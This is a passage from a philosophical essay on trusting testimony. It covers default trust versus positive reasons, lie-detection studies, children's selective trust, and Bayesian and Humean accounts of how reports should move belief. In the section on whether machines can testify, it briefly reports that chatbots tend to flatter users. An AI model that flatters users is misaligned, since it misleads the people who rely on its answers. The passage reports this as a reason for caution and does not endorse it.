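Patrizio also argues that philosophers have judged the two policies too narrowly. Reductionists ask what share of a hearer's beliefs will be false. If that were all that mattered, the best policy would be to believe people only when they could not possibly be lying or mistaken. Anyone who followed it would avoid error by learning almost nothing. William James made the underlying point in 1896 that gaining truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that pursuing one can harm the other.

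To show that both aims matter, Patrizio compares two imaginary people. Randy forms beliefs so cautiously that he has only one, which is true. Pete is quicker and has a hundred, of which ninety-nine are true. Randy has the better percentage, but most people would rather be Pete. Patrizio thinks non-reductionists have an advantage like Pete's. Suppose Sophie arrives late at a bar and asks the first person she sees whether her friend has come in. He says no, and he is right. Patrizio thinks she has no positive reasons to trust him, so a reductionist policy would stop her from learning something true.

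Patrizio adds that non-reductionists can still be wary when they should be. The philosopher John Greco had argued that hearers sometimes need positive reasons, using the examples of a murder suspect who denies being at the scene and a used-car salesman who says that a car has never had a fault. Patrizio replies that being a suspect, or having a car to sell, is already a defeater.

This argument has several difficulties. A reductionist could say that Sophie, like the lost traveller, does have reasons to trust the stranger she asks. If so, her policy makes her miss fewer truths than Patrizio supposes. Pete's ninety-nine per cent also makes the choice between him and Randy easy. It would be much harder if sixty of his beliefs were true and forty false, and Patrizio offers no formula for weighing the two aims. Much would depend on what the beliefs were about, since a mistake about a pandemic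 could kill someone and a mistake about who is in a bar only wastes a minute.

A policy can also be good overall without giving you a reason to believe a particular claim. Having learned a great deal by trusting strangers does not make the 5G story any more likely. The argument is more convincing as a defence of trusting people in general, and Reid used it that way when he said that bad teaching is usually better than none.

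Patrizio mentions a further benefit of trust, found in a computer simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. When people in the simulation demanded reasons before trusting anyone, they formed small groups of similar people that had little contact with each other. Some of these groups were very reliable and others very unreliable. More trusting communities had larger and more varied groups. If real communities work like this, someone in an unreliable group who demands good reasons before trusting an outsider may never hear from anyone who could correct her.

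### Lackey's two conditions

Lackey rejects what both sides require. She holds that the hearer needs some positive reasons that do not themselves rest on testimony, but these need only be strong enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The speaker must also in fact be reliable. Because the speaker's reliability provides part of the justification, the hearer's reasons do not have to provide all of it, as they do for a reductionist.

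On this view, someone who reads the aliens' notebook is unjustified in believing it because she has no reason to trust it. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions probably has enough reasons from the setting, so she is justified if the stranger is reliable. Lackey's supporters hope that small children can also meet this modest requirement. Fricker proposes a different compromise, in which adults need positive reasons but small children do not.

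An example from Goldberg shows why the speaker matters. Wilma has known Fred for years and knows that he is highly reliable. He tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day, and she believes him. In one version of the story, Fred knows this. In another, he makes it up, which he has never done before, and by luck Barney was there. Wilma has the same evidence and is equally careful in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only if Fred knew.

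This shows that Wilma's knowledge depends on Fred, but it is less clear that her justification does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that was raised against a related theory but is also a problem for Lackey's. Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no way to tell. It would be strange to call your belief in Rebecca's report reasonable and your equally well-supported belief in Umar's unreasonable.

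It seems better to say that the speaker's reliability helps determine whether the hearer gains knowledge, while the hearer's own evidence determines whether she was reasonable to believe him. Lackey's view also offers little help to a hearer who is still deciding whether to believe the speaker. She can ask whether she has reasons to trust him, but the further requirement that he be reliable gives her nothing more to examine.

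### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Many philosophers have thought that a speaker can pass on only what she knows. Memory is similar, since you cannot remember a fact you never knew. Lackey argues that testimony is different. She imagines Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. Stella teaches her nine-year-old pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey thinks the children now know it, although Stella doesn't.

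One can reply that the knowledge came from the biologists who wrote the textbook, and that Stella only passed it on. This reply may save a version of the idea that knowledge has to come from someone who has it, but anyone who gives it must accept that the person who tells you something need not know it herself.

The example also complicates the usual advice to look for a sincere speaker. Stella is insincere by Fricker's definition, because she does not believe what she asserts, but her statement is still reliable because she sticks to the textbook. If she began to teach her own convictions, she would become more sincere but less reliable. Parents deciding whether to trust her lessons should therefore ask how closely she follows the textbook.

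Lackey also describes a speaker whose belief is true but unjustified. An eye doctor tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops do not affect her. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Fred knows nothing about the drops. Lackey thinks Fred can know there was a badger, even though Persia should not have trusted her vision.

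This example is less convincing than Stella's, because Fred is better placed than Persia only because he knows less. If she had mentioned the drops, he should have doubted her too. Still, Persia's eyes were working and she reported what she saw, so Fred's belief is not true by luck in the way that Wilma's was when Fred invented his story.

### Taking responsibility for the truth

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think all these accounts miss what is special about telling someone something. A fingerprint you leave in an ice-cream shop is evidence that you were there, whether or not you wanted to leave it. But if you tell a friend that the shop is open, you are inviting her to trust you and taking responsibility for the truth of what you say. On their view, known as the assurance view, her belief is justified at least partly by your assurance, which is not a piece of evidence.

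According to Hinchman, a speaker who tells a hearer something intends to give her a reason to believe it, intends her to recognise this, and intends her to gain the reason directly by recognising it. This fits the way people react when a source is wrong. Someone who knowingly tells you the wrong temperature has wronged you, whereas a thermometer that is ten degrees out is a nuisance. You can also pass a challenge back to the person who told you. If your friend told you that the shop is open and somebody doubts it, you can tell them to ask your friend.

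Lackey's objection uses the example of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend assured only you, but it is hard to see why that should make your belief better supported than hers.

People often take more care when they vouch for something, as a defender might point out, but Evelyn benefits from that care too. She may even be better off, since spies value overheard conversations partly because nobody has tailored them for a spy. The assurance gives you a right to complain to your friend if the shop is shut, which Evelyn lacks, but that right does not make the shop more likely to be open.

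Small children are another problem for the view. Hinchman's conditions require a hearer to recognise one person's intentions about what another person will recognise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children typically cannot do this until about five or six, but they learn a great deal from their parents before then.

### Whether a machine can testify

If testimony requires someone to take responsibility, a chatbot's answer may not be testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most definitions require the source to intend to communicate. Bell assumes that present AI systems have no such intentions, though some philosophers disagree. Under one part of Lackey's looser definition, an act of communication is testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information, whatever the speaker intended. A chatbot's answer might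 qualify, if producing it counts as an act of communication.

Ori Freiman has introduced the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald has revised the concept of an epistemic authority so that an AI can be one. Bell doubts that new definitions help much with questions such as when to rely on a machine. He proposes treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use models, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set aside the dispute over beliefs and intentions. They argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people, and that a system can track the truth reliably without understanding it.

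The eavesdropper example supports their approach from the hearer's side. Nobody vouches for anything to Evelyn, but she still learns that the shop is open. Someone who reads a machine's answer could also learn from it if the machine is reliable, whether or not philosophers call the answer testimony. People can also vouch for a machine. If a hospital tells a patient that its program for reading chest X-rays is accurate, she has the hospital's ordinary testimony about the program.

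It is much less clear that the default right to believe people extends to machines. Reid relied on a natural human tendency to speak the truth. Burge took intelligible sentences as a sign of a rational source, but if Bell is right, present systems produce such sentences without the beliefs and intentions Burge had in mind. Graham has argued elsewhere that social norms keep people fairly honest, but a machine does not feel ashamed when caught in a falsehood. Chatbots also tend to flatter users, which Bell gives as one reason to ask when people should rely on them. It is consistent to trust strangers by default and still want evidence that a chatbot is reliable.

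### When no defeater would ever surface

Nobody but the nurse heard your brother's last words, and she says he forgave you. A non-reductionist would say you may believe her if you have no reason to doubt her. But you would probably have no such reason even if she had made the words up. When a bus company prints the wrong times, passengers miss their buses and complain, so the absence of complaints is some evidence that a timetable is right, but if the nurse's report is false, nobody may be able to complain.

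On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, you can remain entitled to believe a source that has become unreliable if you have no way to tell. This isn't absurd, since justified beliefs can be false, but it means you could be entitled to believe a false account of your brother's death from the nurse for the rest of your life and never discover that she was wrong.

Patrizio's defence of Tracy's rule is also weaker for claims that nobody can ever check. He thinks a hearer may believe an anonymous post without being gullible if there was no defeater that she should have found, and he supposes that such posts would probably be quite reliable in her world. That supposition is plausible if mistakes tend to come to light. But a source of uncheckable claims could be wrong every time without anyone collecting evidence against it, and nobody can count the truths gained and errors avoided by believing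 such claims.

Non-reductionists can still ask how the speaker could have found out. If she had no way of knowing, that is a defeater even when nobody can show that she is wrong. This defeats the medium's claim that your brother is at peace, but not the claim of the nurse, who was standing by the bed.

On Lackey's view, you need some reasons to trust the nurse, and her presence at the bedside and lack of an obvious motive to lie may be enough. She must also be reliable. If she is, you may know what your brother said, though you can never confirm that you know it.

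According to Moran and Hinchman, the nurse gave you more than evidence, because she told you herself and took responsibility for the truth of what she said. If she lied, you would have a right to blame her that a visitor who overheard her from the corridor would not. But you will never find out whether she lied, so this right gives you no further protection against believing something false.

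## Whether hearers can tell good testimony from bad

Fricker's local reductionism and Goldberg and Henderson's version of default trust both rely on hearers to notice signs of dishonesty, a skill that people may not have. If hearers cannot tell honest speakers from liars, local reductionism leaves them with few justified beliefs from testimony, and default trust loses its safeguard. Psychologists have tested this skill since the 1940s.

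### Catching liars by watching them

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. On average the judges were right 54% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half the statements were lies in nearly all the studies. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 short statements, usually on video, from 16 strangers. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had special training or a lie detector, or already knew the speakers.

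Hearers recognised about 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. When they called a statement a lie, they were right about 56% of the time. The best of the 292 groups for which Bond and DePaulo had percentages averaged only 73% accuracy. Graham points out in *Deception detection research* that police officers and judges did no better than students. People who were confident of their judgements were no more accurate than others.

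People seem to miss lies more because liars behave much like honest people than because hearers look for the wrong signs. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared these two explanations, and its meta-analyses favoured the first. Many people do look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 75 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, nearly two thirds said that liars avoid eye contact, which has turned out to be unrelated to lying. But teaching people the right signs cannot help much if those signs are so faint. Honest people who badly want to be believed also tend to look dishonest.

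Fricker objected that people who fail to detect lies in the laboratory might still detect them in ordinary life, where a liar acts in bad faith and fears discovery. Similarly, a brain in a vat gets everything wrong by perception, but this doesn't show that the rest of us do.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine designed an experiment that largely meets this objection. Students played a quiz for money with a partner who was secretly working for him. The experimenter left the room on a pretext, and the partner suggested looking at the answers. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it afterwards in a recorded interview. Nobody had told them to lie, and they had a good deal to hide. Levine also persuaded seven honest students to record false confessions. He then showed 127 people a selection of the interviews, and they judged them as follows:

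| What the student said | Judges who were right |
|---|---|
| True confession | 95% |
| False confession | 12% |
| True denial | 56% |
| False denial | 53% |

The judges could hardly tell true denials from false ones, which was the task that mattered. They believed nearly all the confessions, presumably because people seldom confess to something they have not done. That assumption failed here only because Levine had arranged for false confessions; no student in the original group made one unprompted. The judges were therefore relying on their knowledge of people's motives, which would have worked well outside the experiment, and learned almost nothing from the students' faces and voices.

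### Why believing people usually works

Levine's explanation, truth-default theory, is that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and hearers believe them unless something makes them suspicious. Such hearers are bad at spotting lies but usually end up with true beliefs, because they hear so few lies.

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, shows how much depends on the share of statements that are honest. He uses figures from experiments by Levine's group, in which judges believed 77.9% of honest statements and 65.1% of lies. If a share b of all statements is honest, the share of honest statements among those a hearer believes is

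0.779b / (0.779b + 0.651(1 − b)).

When half of all statements are lies, as in most experiments, this comes to about 54%. Suppose instead that 900 of every 1,000 statements are honest. The hearer will believe 701 of these and 65 of the 100 lies, so about 91.5% of what she believes will be honest, compared with 90% if she believed everyone. Watching the speakers led her to reject 35 lies, but also 199 honest statements. That trade-off might be worthwhile if she is buying second-hand cars, but not for most purposes.

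The 90% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure well. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, conclude from earlier research that people are generally honest and most of their lies are fairly harmless. In the best-known study, Bella DePaulo and her colleagues asked 77 students and 70 other adults to record every lie they told for a week. The students reported about two lies a day, or one in every three conversations, and the other adults about one a day, or one in every five. A conversation contains many statements, so the share of statements that were lies must have been much smaller. People may have left some lies out, although they admitted to about twice as many selfish lies as kind ones.

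People vary widely around these averages. Later surveys in several countries found that most people rarely lie and a few lie a great deal. Levine also found that some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth, and those people may lie more because they get away with it. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, had an honest manner that fooled professional investigators. Relying on most people's honesty therefore works well on average but fails badly with someone like Madoff.

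### How people find out about lies

In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues, 202 students described a recent occasion when they had discovered that someone had lied to them. In 32% of cases a third party had given the liar away, as when a friend mentions seeing a supposedly ill person at the county fair. Physical evidence, such as cigarette ends in the car of a man who said he had given up smoking, exposed 18% of the lies, and confessions exposed 14%. Most of the other cases involved a combination of these and similar clues. The liar's behaviour alone had been enough in about 2%. More than 85% of the discoveries came after the conversation, often days or weeks later.

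The students could describe only lies they had discovered, so the study cannot show how many they missed. DePaulo's diaries give some indication. The students who kept them reported that about 23% of their own lies had been discovered, and the other adults reported 15%.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, think people are much better at protecting themselves than the lie-detection experiments suggest. They accept that it is hard to spot a liar by his manner, but argue that hearers can also consider whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the speaker knows about the subject, and whether he would gain by misleading them. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we still pay some attention to where they are going, and more when someone looks drunk or aggressive.

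This account conflicts with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people believe whatever they hear and correct themselves only afterwards. Gilbert's participants read invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

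Sperber and colleagues also argue from evolution. Speakers often gain by deceiving people. If hearers had no defence, they would lose so much by listening that they would eventually stop, and human communication would collapse. Since it hasn't, hearers must be fairly good at deciding whom to trust.

Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, replies that communication would also survive if speakers were mostly honest for some other reason. He grants that people watch for deception, but thinks this makes only a minor difference to how many falsehoods they believe. In his view, careful checking works well, but people rarely do it because it takes effort. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, answers by arguing that speakers are honest largely because they expect hearers to check.

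Experiments with video recordings cannot settle this disagreement. A judge who watches a stranger for a minute cannot question his friends later, so he has no reason to worry that she will. If Sperber is right, vigilance helps mostly by deterring lies, and a count of detected lies leaves those out. Even then, Michaelian's calculation would hold, and hearers would still gain very little by studying speakers' faces.

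### Children choosing whom to believe

Lie detection concerns sincerity, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong out of ignorance. Studies of small children show that people learn early to allow for this. According to Sperber and colleagues, babies of 16 months notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false. So Reid was mistaken if he thought small children believe everything.

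In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which adult had been right or wrong tended to accept the accurate adult's name for the new object, while the other children showed no preference.

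Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues made the task harder in 2007 by varying how often each adult was right. The four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult in every version, even when one had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%. The three-year-olds did so only when one adult had been right every time, and showed no reliable preference at 75% against 25% or even 75% against 0%. They seem to have noticed whether an adult had made any mistakes, but not how many.

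Yuanyuan Tong and colleagues combined 88 such experiments in 2020, covering children from three to six. Overall, the children clearly preferred the more knowledgeable speaker, and four-year-olds did so more than three-year-olds. When the more knowledgeable speaker was less appealing in other ways, such as by being unkind, three-year-olds did not prefer that speaker, but children of four to six still did.

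These results help reductionists answer critics' old objection that a three-year-old has no evidence of her parents' reliability. She evidently collects such evidence and can sometimes use it. But the experiments make this easier than it is at home, where she usually hears only one person and nobody contradicts him. In the experiments, she hears two people contradict each other moments after one of them has misnamed objects. A good record at naming objects is also a limited guide to whether someone is right about anything else.

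### Counting the details that someone could check

Some psychologists now look for signs of lying in what a speaker says instead of in the speaker's face. In the verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced in 2014, an investigator counts the checkable details in a statement but does not have to check them. "I went for a walk in town" contains almost none. "I bought a coffee at the station kiosk with my bank card and then met my sister" contains several, because the bank has a record and the sister can answer questions. Liars want to sound detailed but do not want to be caught, so they should offer fewer checkable details.

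Bruno Verschuere and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2021 and found that truthful people gave more checkable details than liars, by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the numbers of details follow bell curves, an investigator using the best possible cut-off would correctly sort an even mix of truths and lies about 58% of the time, only a little better than the 54% that untrained people achieve by watching.

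The method seems to work better when the investigator says beforehand that she may check the details. In an experiment by Nahari and her colleagues, this warning led truthful people to add checkable details, while liars did not, presumably because they had none. The warning is less fair to an honest man who spent the evening alone with a book, since he has no such details to add. A liar can also borrow details from a real trip to town on another day.

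Verschuere and other colleagues reported in 2023 that simpler advice can also help. Across nine studies, people who could use any clue did no better than chance, while those told to judge only by how detailed a statement was could tell truths from lies. Hearers may therefore do badly partly because they pay attention to too many clues. This qualifies Hartwig's conclusion about faint signs, which applies much more to behaviour than to what people say.

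### Reasons for trust without lie detection

Michaelian and the philosopher Joseph Shieber have used the lie-detection research against Fricker. She wrote that a speaker's manner "very frequently" betrays insincerity, but the experiments show that a hearer's impression that a speaker seemed normal is very weak evidence that the speaker is sincere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that, given these findings, local reductionism makes justified belief too hard to get. The encyclopedia cites Sperber and Harris for opposing empirical arguments.

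Fricker replies that hearers have other evidence. A shop assistant has no obvious reason to lie about whether your shoes are in stock, and a man who says he took an umbrella to work on a wet day is saying nothing surprising. Graham accepts that these are reasons, but points out that they often depend on what other people have told us and may not always be available. In 2024 Fricker wrote that if people do lack the skill she described, she is "happy" to conclude that they are sometimes too credulous.

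She doesn't have to concede that much. The confessions in Levine's experiment show that people can use motives sensibly, and the experiments with children show that they can use past accuracy. But given the research, she can no longer hope that hearers will find a reason in the speaker's manner whenever they have no other. With a complete stranger, hearers usually have to rely on what they know about people in general, as the lost traveller did.

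This is less of a problem for non-reductionists, since believing people by default is about as accurate as watching them for signs of lying. But non-reductionists should not rely much on the requirement that hearers be alert. Graham thinks Goldberg and Henderson should withdraw that requirement if it means watching for signs of lying. A hearer can still look for contradictions and for claims that don't fit what she knows, which would have helped Tracy with the anonymous post about 5G.

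Michaelian's position is between the two camps. He thinks most beliefs from testimony are justified because most speakers are honest, but that they are usually not knowledge at first, because the hearer would have believed a lie just as readily. A belief can become knowledge later, once enough time has passed that a lie would probably have come out. If your neighbour says he has sold his house, you will know within a few months, because if he had lied he would still be living there. If a man on a train says he once had a dog, he is very probably telling the truth, but you would also have believed a lie, and you will never see him again to discover it.

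## How far a report should move belief

A man on a train says that he once had a dog, and you reasonably believe him. If he said in the same tone that he once had a wolf, you should be much more doubtful, because far fewer people have kept wolves. Philosophers and statisticians describe such differences by measuring degrees of belief as probabilities between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.75 can also be written as odds of 3 to 1.

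Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the odds a hearer should accept after hearing a report:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose half of all men of the speaker's age have had a dog, one in 10,000 has kept a wolf, and the likelihood ratio is 100 whether he says he has had a dog or kept a wolf. Saying he has had a dog raises the odds that he has from 1:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99%. Saying he has kept a wolf raises the odds that he has from 1:9,999 to about 1:100, so the claim is still very probably false.

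Counting shows why the rule works. Of a million such men, 100 have kept a wolf. If one in ten of those mentions it on trains, ten men tell a true story. If one in a thousand of the other men invents a wolf, about a thousand tell a false one. The man you met is one of about 1,010 who tell the story, and only ten of them are telling the truth.

These figures are guesses, since nobody has counted wolf stories on trains. The rule is still useful because it shows which guesses matter. If a fishmonger would call his fish fresh whether or not it was, his claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change your belief. A hearer who starts with a probability of zero will stay there whatever anyone tells her, because zero times any number is zero.

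The rule also prevents a common confusion about error rates. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) treats the Miller–Rabin test for primes as one kind of source. Non-primes pass a trial at most a quarter of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4. But only about 1 in 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so if you pick one at random and it passes once, the rule guarantees odds of only 4 to 229, not the 3 to 1 the error rate might suggest. Fifteen passes raise the guaranteed odds to more than four million to 1.

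### The lottery

A newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, and it prints the right number 99% of the time. When it names ticket 79, readers can reasonably believe it, even though that ticket had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Comparing that chance with the newspaper's 1% error rate would make a mistake seem far more likely, but by that reasoning nobody should ever believe a lottery result.

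Suppose a newspaper that names the winning lottery ticket correctly 99% of the time reports that ticket 79 has won, out of one million tickets. If ticket 79 did win, the probability that the newspaper names it is 0.99. If another ticket won, and the newspaper's errors fall evenly on the 999,999 losing tickets, the probability that it names ticket 79 is 0.01 divided by 999,999, or about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99 × 999,999. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives odds of 99 to 1 that ticket 79 won, so this report is as reliable as the newspaper usually is. A sceptic who rejects it because the newspaper's 1% error rate far exceeds ticket 79's one-in-a-million chance of winning has used the probability of any mistake instead of the probability of this one.

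Now suppose you have not seen the newspaper, and a woman who bought one ticket tells you she has won. The winner would certainly say so, but so would 1% of the losers. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 100, which raises the odds from 1 to 999,999 to about 1 to 10,000. If every ticket holder talked to you, you would hear one true claim and about 10,000 false ones.

The newspaper and the losing ticket-holders both say something false 1% of the time. But a newspaper error could produce any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it rarely produces a particular one, while every loser who lies claims to have won. To put the odds that the woman is telling the truth at 100 to 1, you would need to think that a loser like her would claim to have won only about once in 100 million times.

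### Hume on miracles

Hume's chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* is famous for the question of whether a rare event can be credible on someone's word. Hume imagines someone telling him that a dead man has come back to life. He asks which would be the greater miracle, that the report is false or that the event happened, and says that he will "always reject the greater miracle".

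*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) shows that Hume's rule works for a test with only two possible results. If a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 999 times in 1,000 whether or not the person has it, then testing a million people will produce about one true positive and 1,000 false ones. A positive result is probably wrong because the test's errors are more common than the condition.

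But Hume's rule would also make readers reject the newspaper's report about ticket 79, since a 1% error rate is far higher than one in a million. Millican says that Hume overlooked how many ways a report can be false. Millican's revised rule, which holds almost exactly for very rare events, is that a report can raise the probability of such an event above 50% only if a false report of that same event would be even rarer than the event. The report from the woman with the ticket doesn't meet this condition, but the newspaper's does, because it would wrongly name ticket 79 only once in about 100 million draws.

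Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* reprints a 1760s reply to Hume by Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work after Bayes died. Price used lotteries to argue that improbability alone does not make testimony less credible. A hearer should worry only that the witness is lying or mistaken, and an unlikely number is as easy to read as any other. Price also saw that a motive to deceive can give a hearer reason to doubt. Suppose some people have bet that a particular number will come up first. They will doubt a man who reports that number if he knows about the bet, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of it.

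The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later calculated how a motive to lie affects the credibility of a report. In his example, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces which of 1,000 numbers came up. If he favours no number when he lies, his report is 90% likely to be true. If he has staked money on number 79 and names it in one of every nine lies, a report of 79 is only 7.5% likely to be true.

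Price went wrong when he extended his argument from numbers to colours. He imagined someone drawing a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten. He thought the odds would still be 9 to 1 that a report of a black ball was true. But in 1,000 draws, the black ball will come up about ten times, and the witness will correctly say "black" nine times. A white ball will come up 990 times, and he will wrongly say "black" 99 times. Only nine of his 108 reports of black are true, so the odds are 11 to 1 against. This case is like the genetic test, because a witness who is wrong about a white ball can only say "black".

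Earman thinks the details determine whether a reported miracle is more like the lottery or the heap of balls. If a witness says that a man walked across a lake, the hearer has to ask what else the witness might have seen, and how often seeing that would have led to the same report. Earman grants Hume that for any witness who sometimes lies or errs, there is some story too improbable to believe on that witness's word. But it doesn't follow that some stories are too improbable to believe on the word of any possible witness. If the hearer initially gives an event any probability above zero, however small, a report of it can be believable when the chance of a false report is low enough.

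Earman accuses Hume of treating a long experience without exceptions as complete proof that there are none, which gives any reported exception a starting probability of zero. An Indian prince who had never seen ice could then never learn from travellers that it exists, and scientists could never accept a report that contradicted an established law. Hume seems to have noticed the difficulty, since he says only that the prince would need very strong testimony. He even allows that consistent reports from every country could establish that the whole earth went dark for eight days in 1600. But he says that no number of courtiers could convince him that Queen Elizabeth had come back to life a month after her burial.

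Earman calls Hume's rule an "unhelpful tautology" because it amounts to believing a miracle only when the testimony makes it more probable than not. That is too harsh if we read the rule in Millican's revised form, which requires the hearer to find out how often people falsely report this kind of event. The second half of Hume's chapter is largely about such false reports. He points out that people enjoy wonders and like to pass them on, and that a believer may knowingly tell a false story for a holy cause. These remarks are much more useful than his attempt at a general proof, because they give a reason to think false reports of miracles are common.

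Bayes' rule determines how far a given report should move someone's belief, but not what probability they should start from. As Millican notes, a Christian agrees with Hume that dead people normally stay dead, and believes that God made an exception. Millican thinks the best reason to reject reports of such exceptions is that nobody has produced good evidence of any supernatural intervention, despite a very large number of claims. A believer will dispute that, and Bayes' rule cannot settle the disagreement.

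Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, objects that the experience Hume relies on is itself mostly testimony. We know that the dead stay dead mostly because others have told us. Palonen supposes that a great many witnesses have reported an ordinary event and one reports a rare event. Each additional report of the ordinary event makes the rare event seem rarer, but also makes witnesses in general seem more reliable. Under his assumptions, the two effects balance, and a single report gives the rare event a probability of about one half. Even if three earlier reports of the rare event have turned out to be false, the probability is still about 0.2.

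His result depends on the assumption that a witness to an ordinary event is as likely to report a wonder as a witness to a wonder is to report an ordinary event. That may be right for a physicist's detector, but it is doubtful for people. Hardly anyone invents an uneventful walk by a lake, so millions of accurate reports of uneventful walks are little evidence of how often people invent eventful ones.

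### When reliability is uncertain

So far the hearer has known how often the source is wrong. She usually doesn't know this about a stranger, and what he says may change her opinion of him as well as of the claim. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, study how evidence from imperfect instruments should affect belief, and philosophers have applied their model to human witnesses. In the model's simplest form, a source is either fully reliable and always gives the right answer, or unreliable and answers at random. The hearer does not know which, and her trust is the probability she assigns to the source being reliable.

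Say that a claim has a probability of 0.1, the hearer's trust is 0.5, and an unreliable source says "yes" half the time. In 1,000 such cases, the sources would answer as follows:

| Situation | Cases | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 50 | 50 |
| Claim true, source unreliable | 50 | 25 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 450 | 0 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 450 | 225 |

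The claim is true in 75 of the 300 cases where the source answers "yes", so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The source is reliable in only 50 of those cases, so trust in it falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The hearer should therefore become more confident in the claim and less confident in the source. Most of us would respond the same way if an unknown neighbour reported a puma in the park.

If the claim had started at 0.9, the same answer would have raised it to 0.96 and trust to 0.64. In this model, trust rises when the claim was more probable beforehand than a random "yes", and falls when it was less probable. A surprising report can therefore raise trust if a witness answering at random would rarely give it. Suppose a witness names one of 100 train passengers as a thief, and before the report you gave that passenger a probability of 0.1. A witness who picked names at random would choose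 him once in 100 times. Your trust should rise from 0.5 to 0.91, and the probability that he is the thief should rise to 0.92.

The model is too strict about mistakes. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that under it, if a source says "yes" and later "no" to the same question, the hearer must conclude that the source is unreliable and ignore both answers. That would rule out nearly every human witness. The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in which the hearer considers every possible level of reliability, from always right, through right half the time, to always wrong. As reports come in, she revises how likely she thinks each level is.

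A source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, if you know which it is. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes a customer prefer another. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, the customer could ignore the dealer's praise but could not count it against the car.

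### What the simulations found

Merdes and colleagues tested both models on simulated hearers. Each hearer received ten reports on one question from one source, whose accuracy could range from always wrong to always right. The hearers began with a probability of 0.5 for the claim and expected the source to be right about two thirds of the time. For comparison, some hearers never revised their estimate of the source's accuracy. The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and measured how far the hearers' final beliefs were from the truth.

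Hearers who revised their trust in a source using either model ended up about as accurate as those who never revised it, and none of them coped with a source that usually said the opposite of the truth. Olsson's hearers could in principle recognise a consistent liar, but they did not when they began with some trust and no other information.

A calculation with Olsson's model shows why. Suppose the claim is false and a consistent liar keeps saying "yes", just as an honest source would if the claim were true. The first "yes" raises the hearer's belief from 0.5 to 0.67 and leaves her trust in him unchanged. When she hears the second, she thinks the claim is probably true, so she also counts his answer as evidence that he is reliable. Her belief rises to 0.8, and she now expects him to be right 70% of the time. After a third "yes", she is 90% sure of the false claim and trusts him more than when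 they met.

Some of Olsson's hearers knew how often claims of this kind were true. This knowledge helped them identify liars, but it did much less to make their beliefs accurate. When nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, these hearers relied on it so heavily that they practically ignored the reports, and they did worse with good sources than hearers who never revised their trust.

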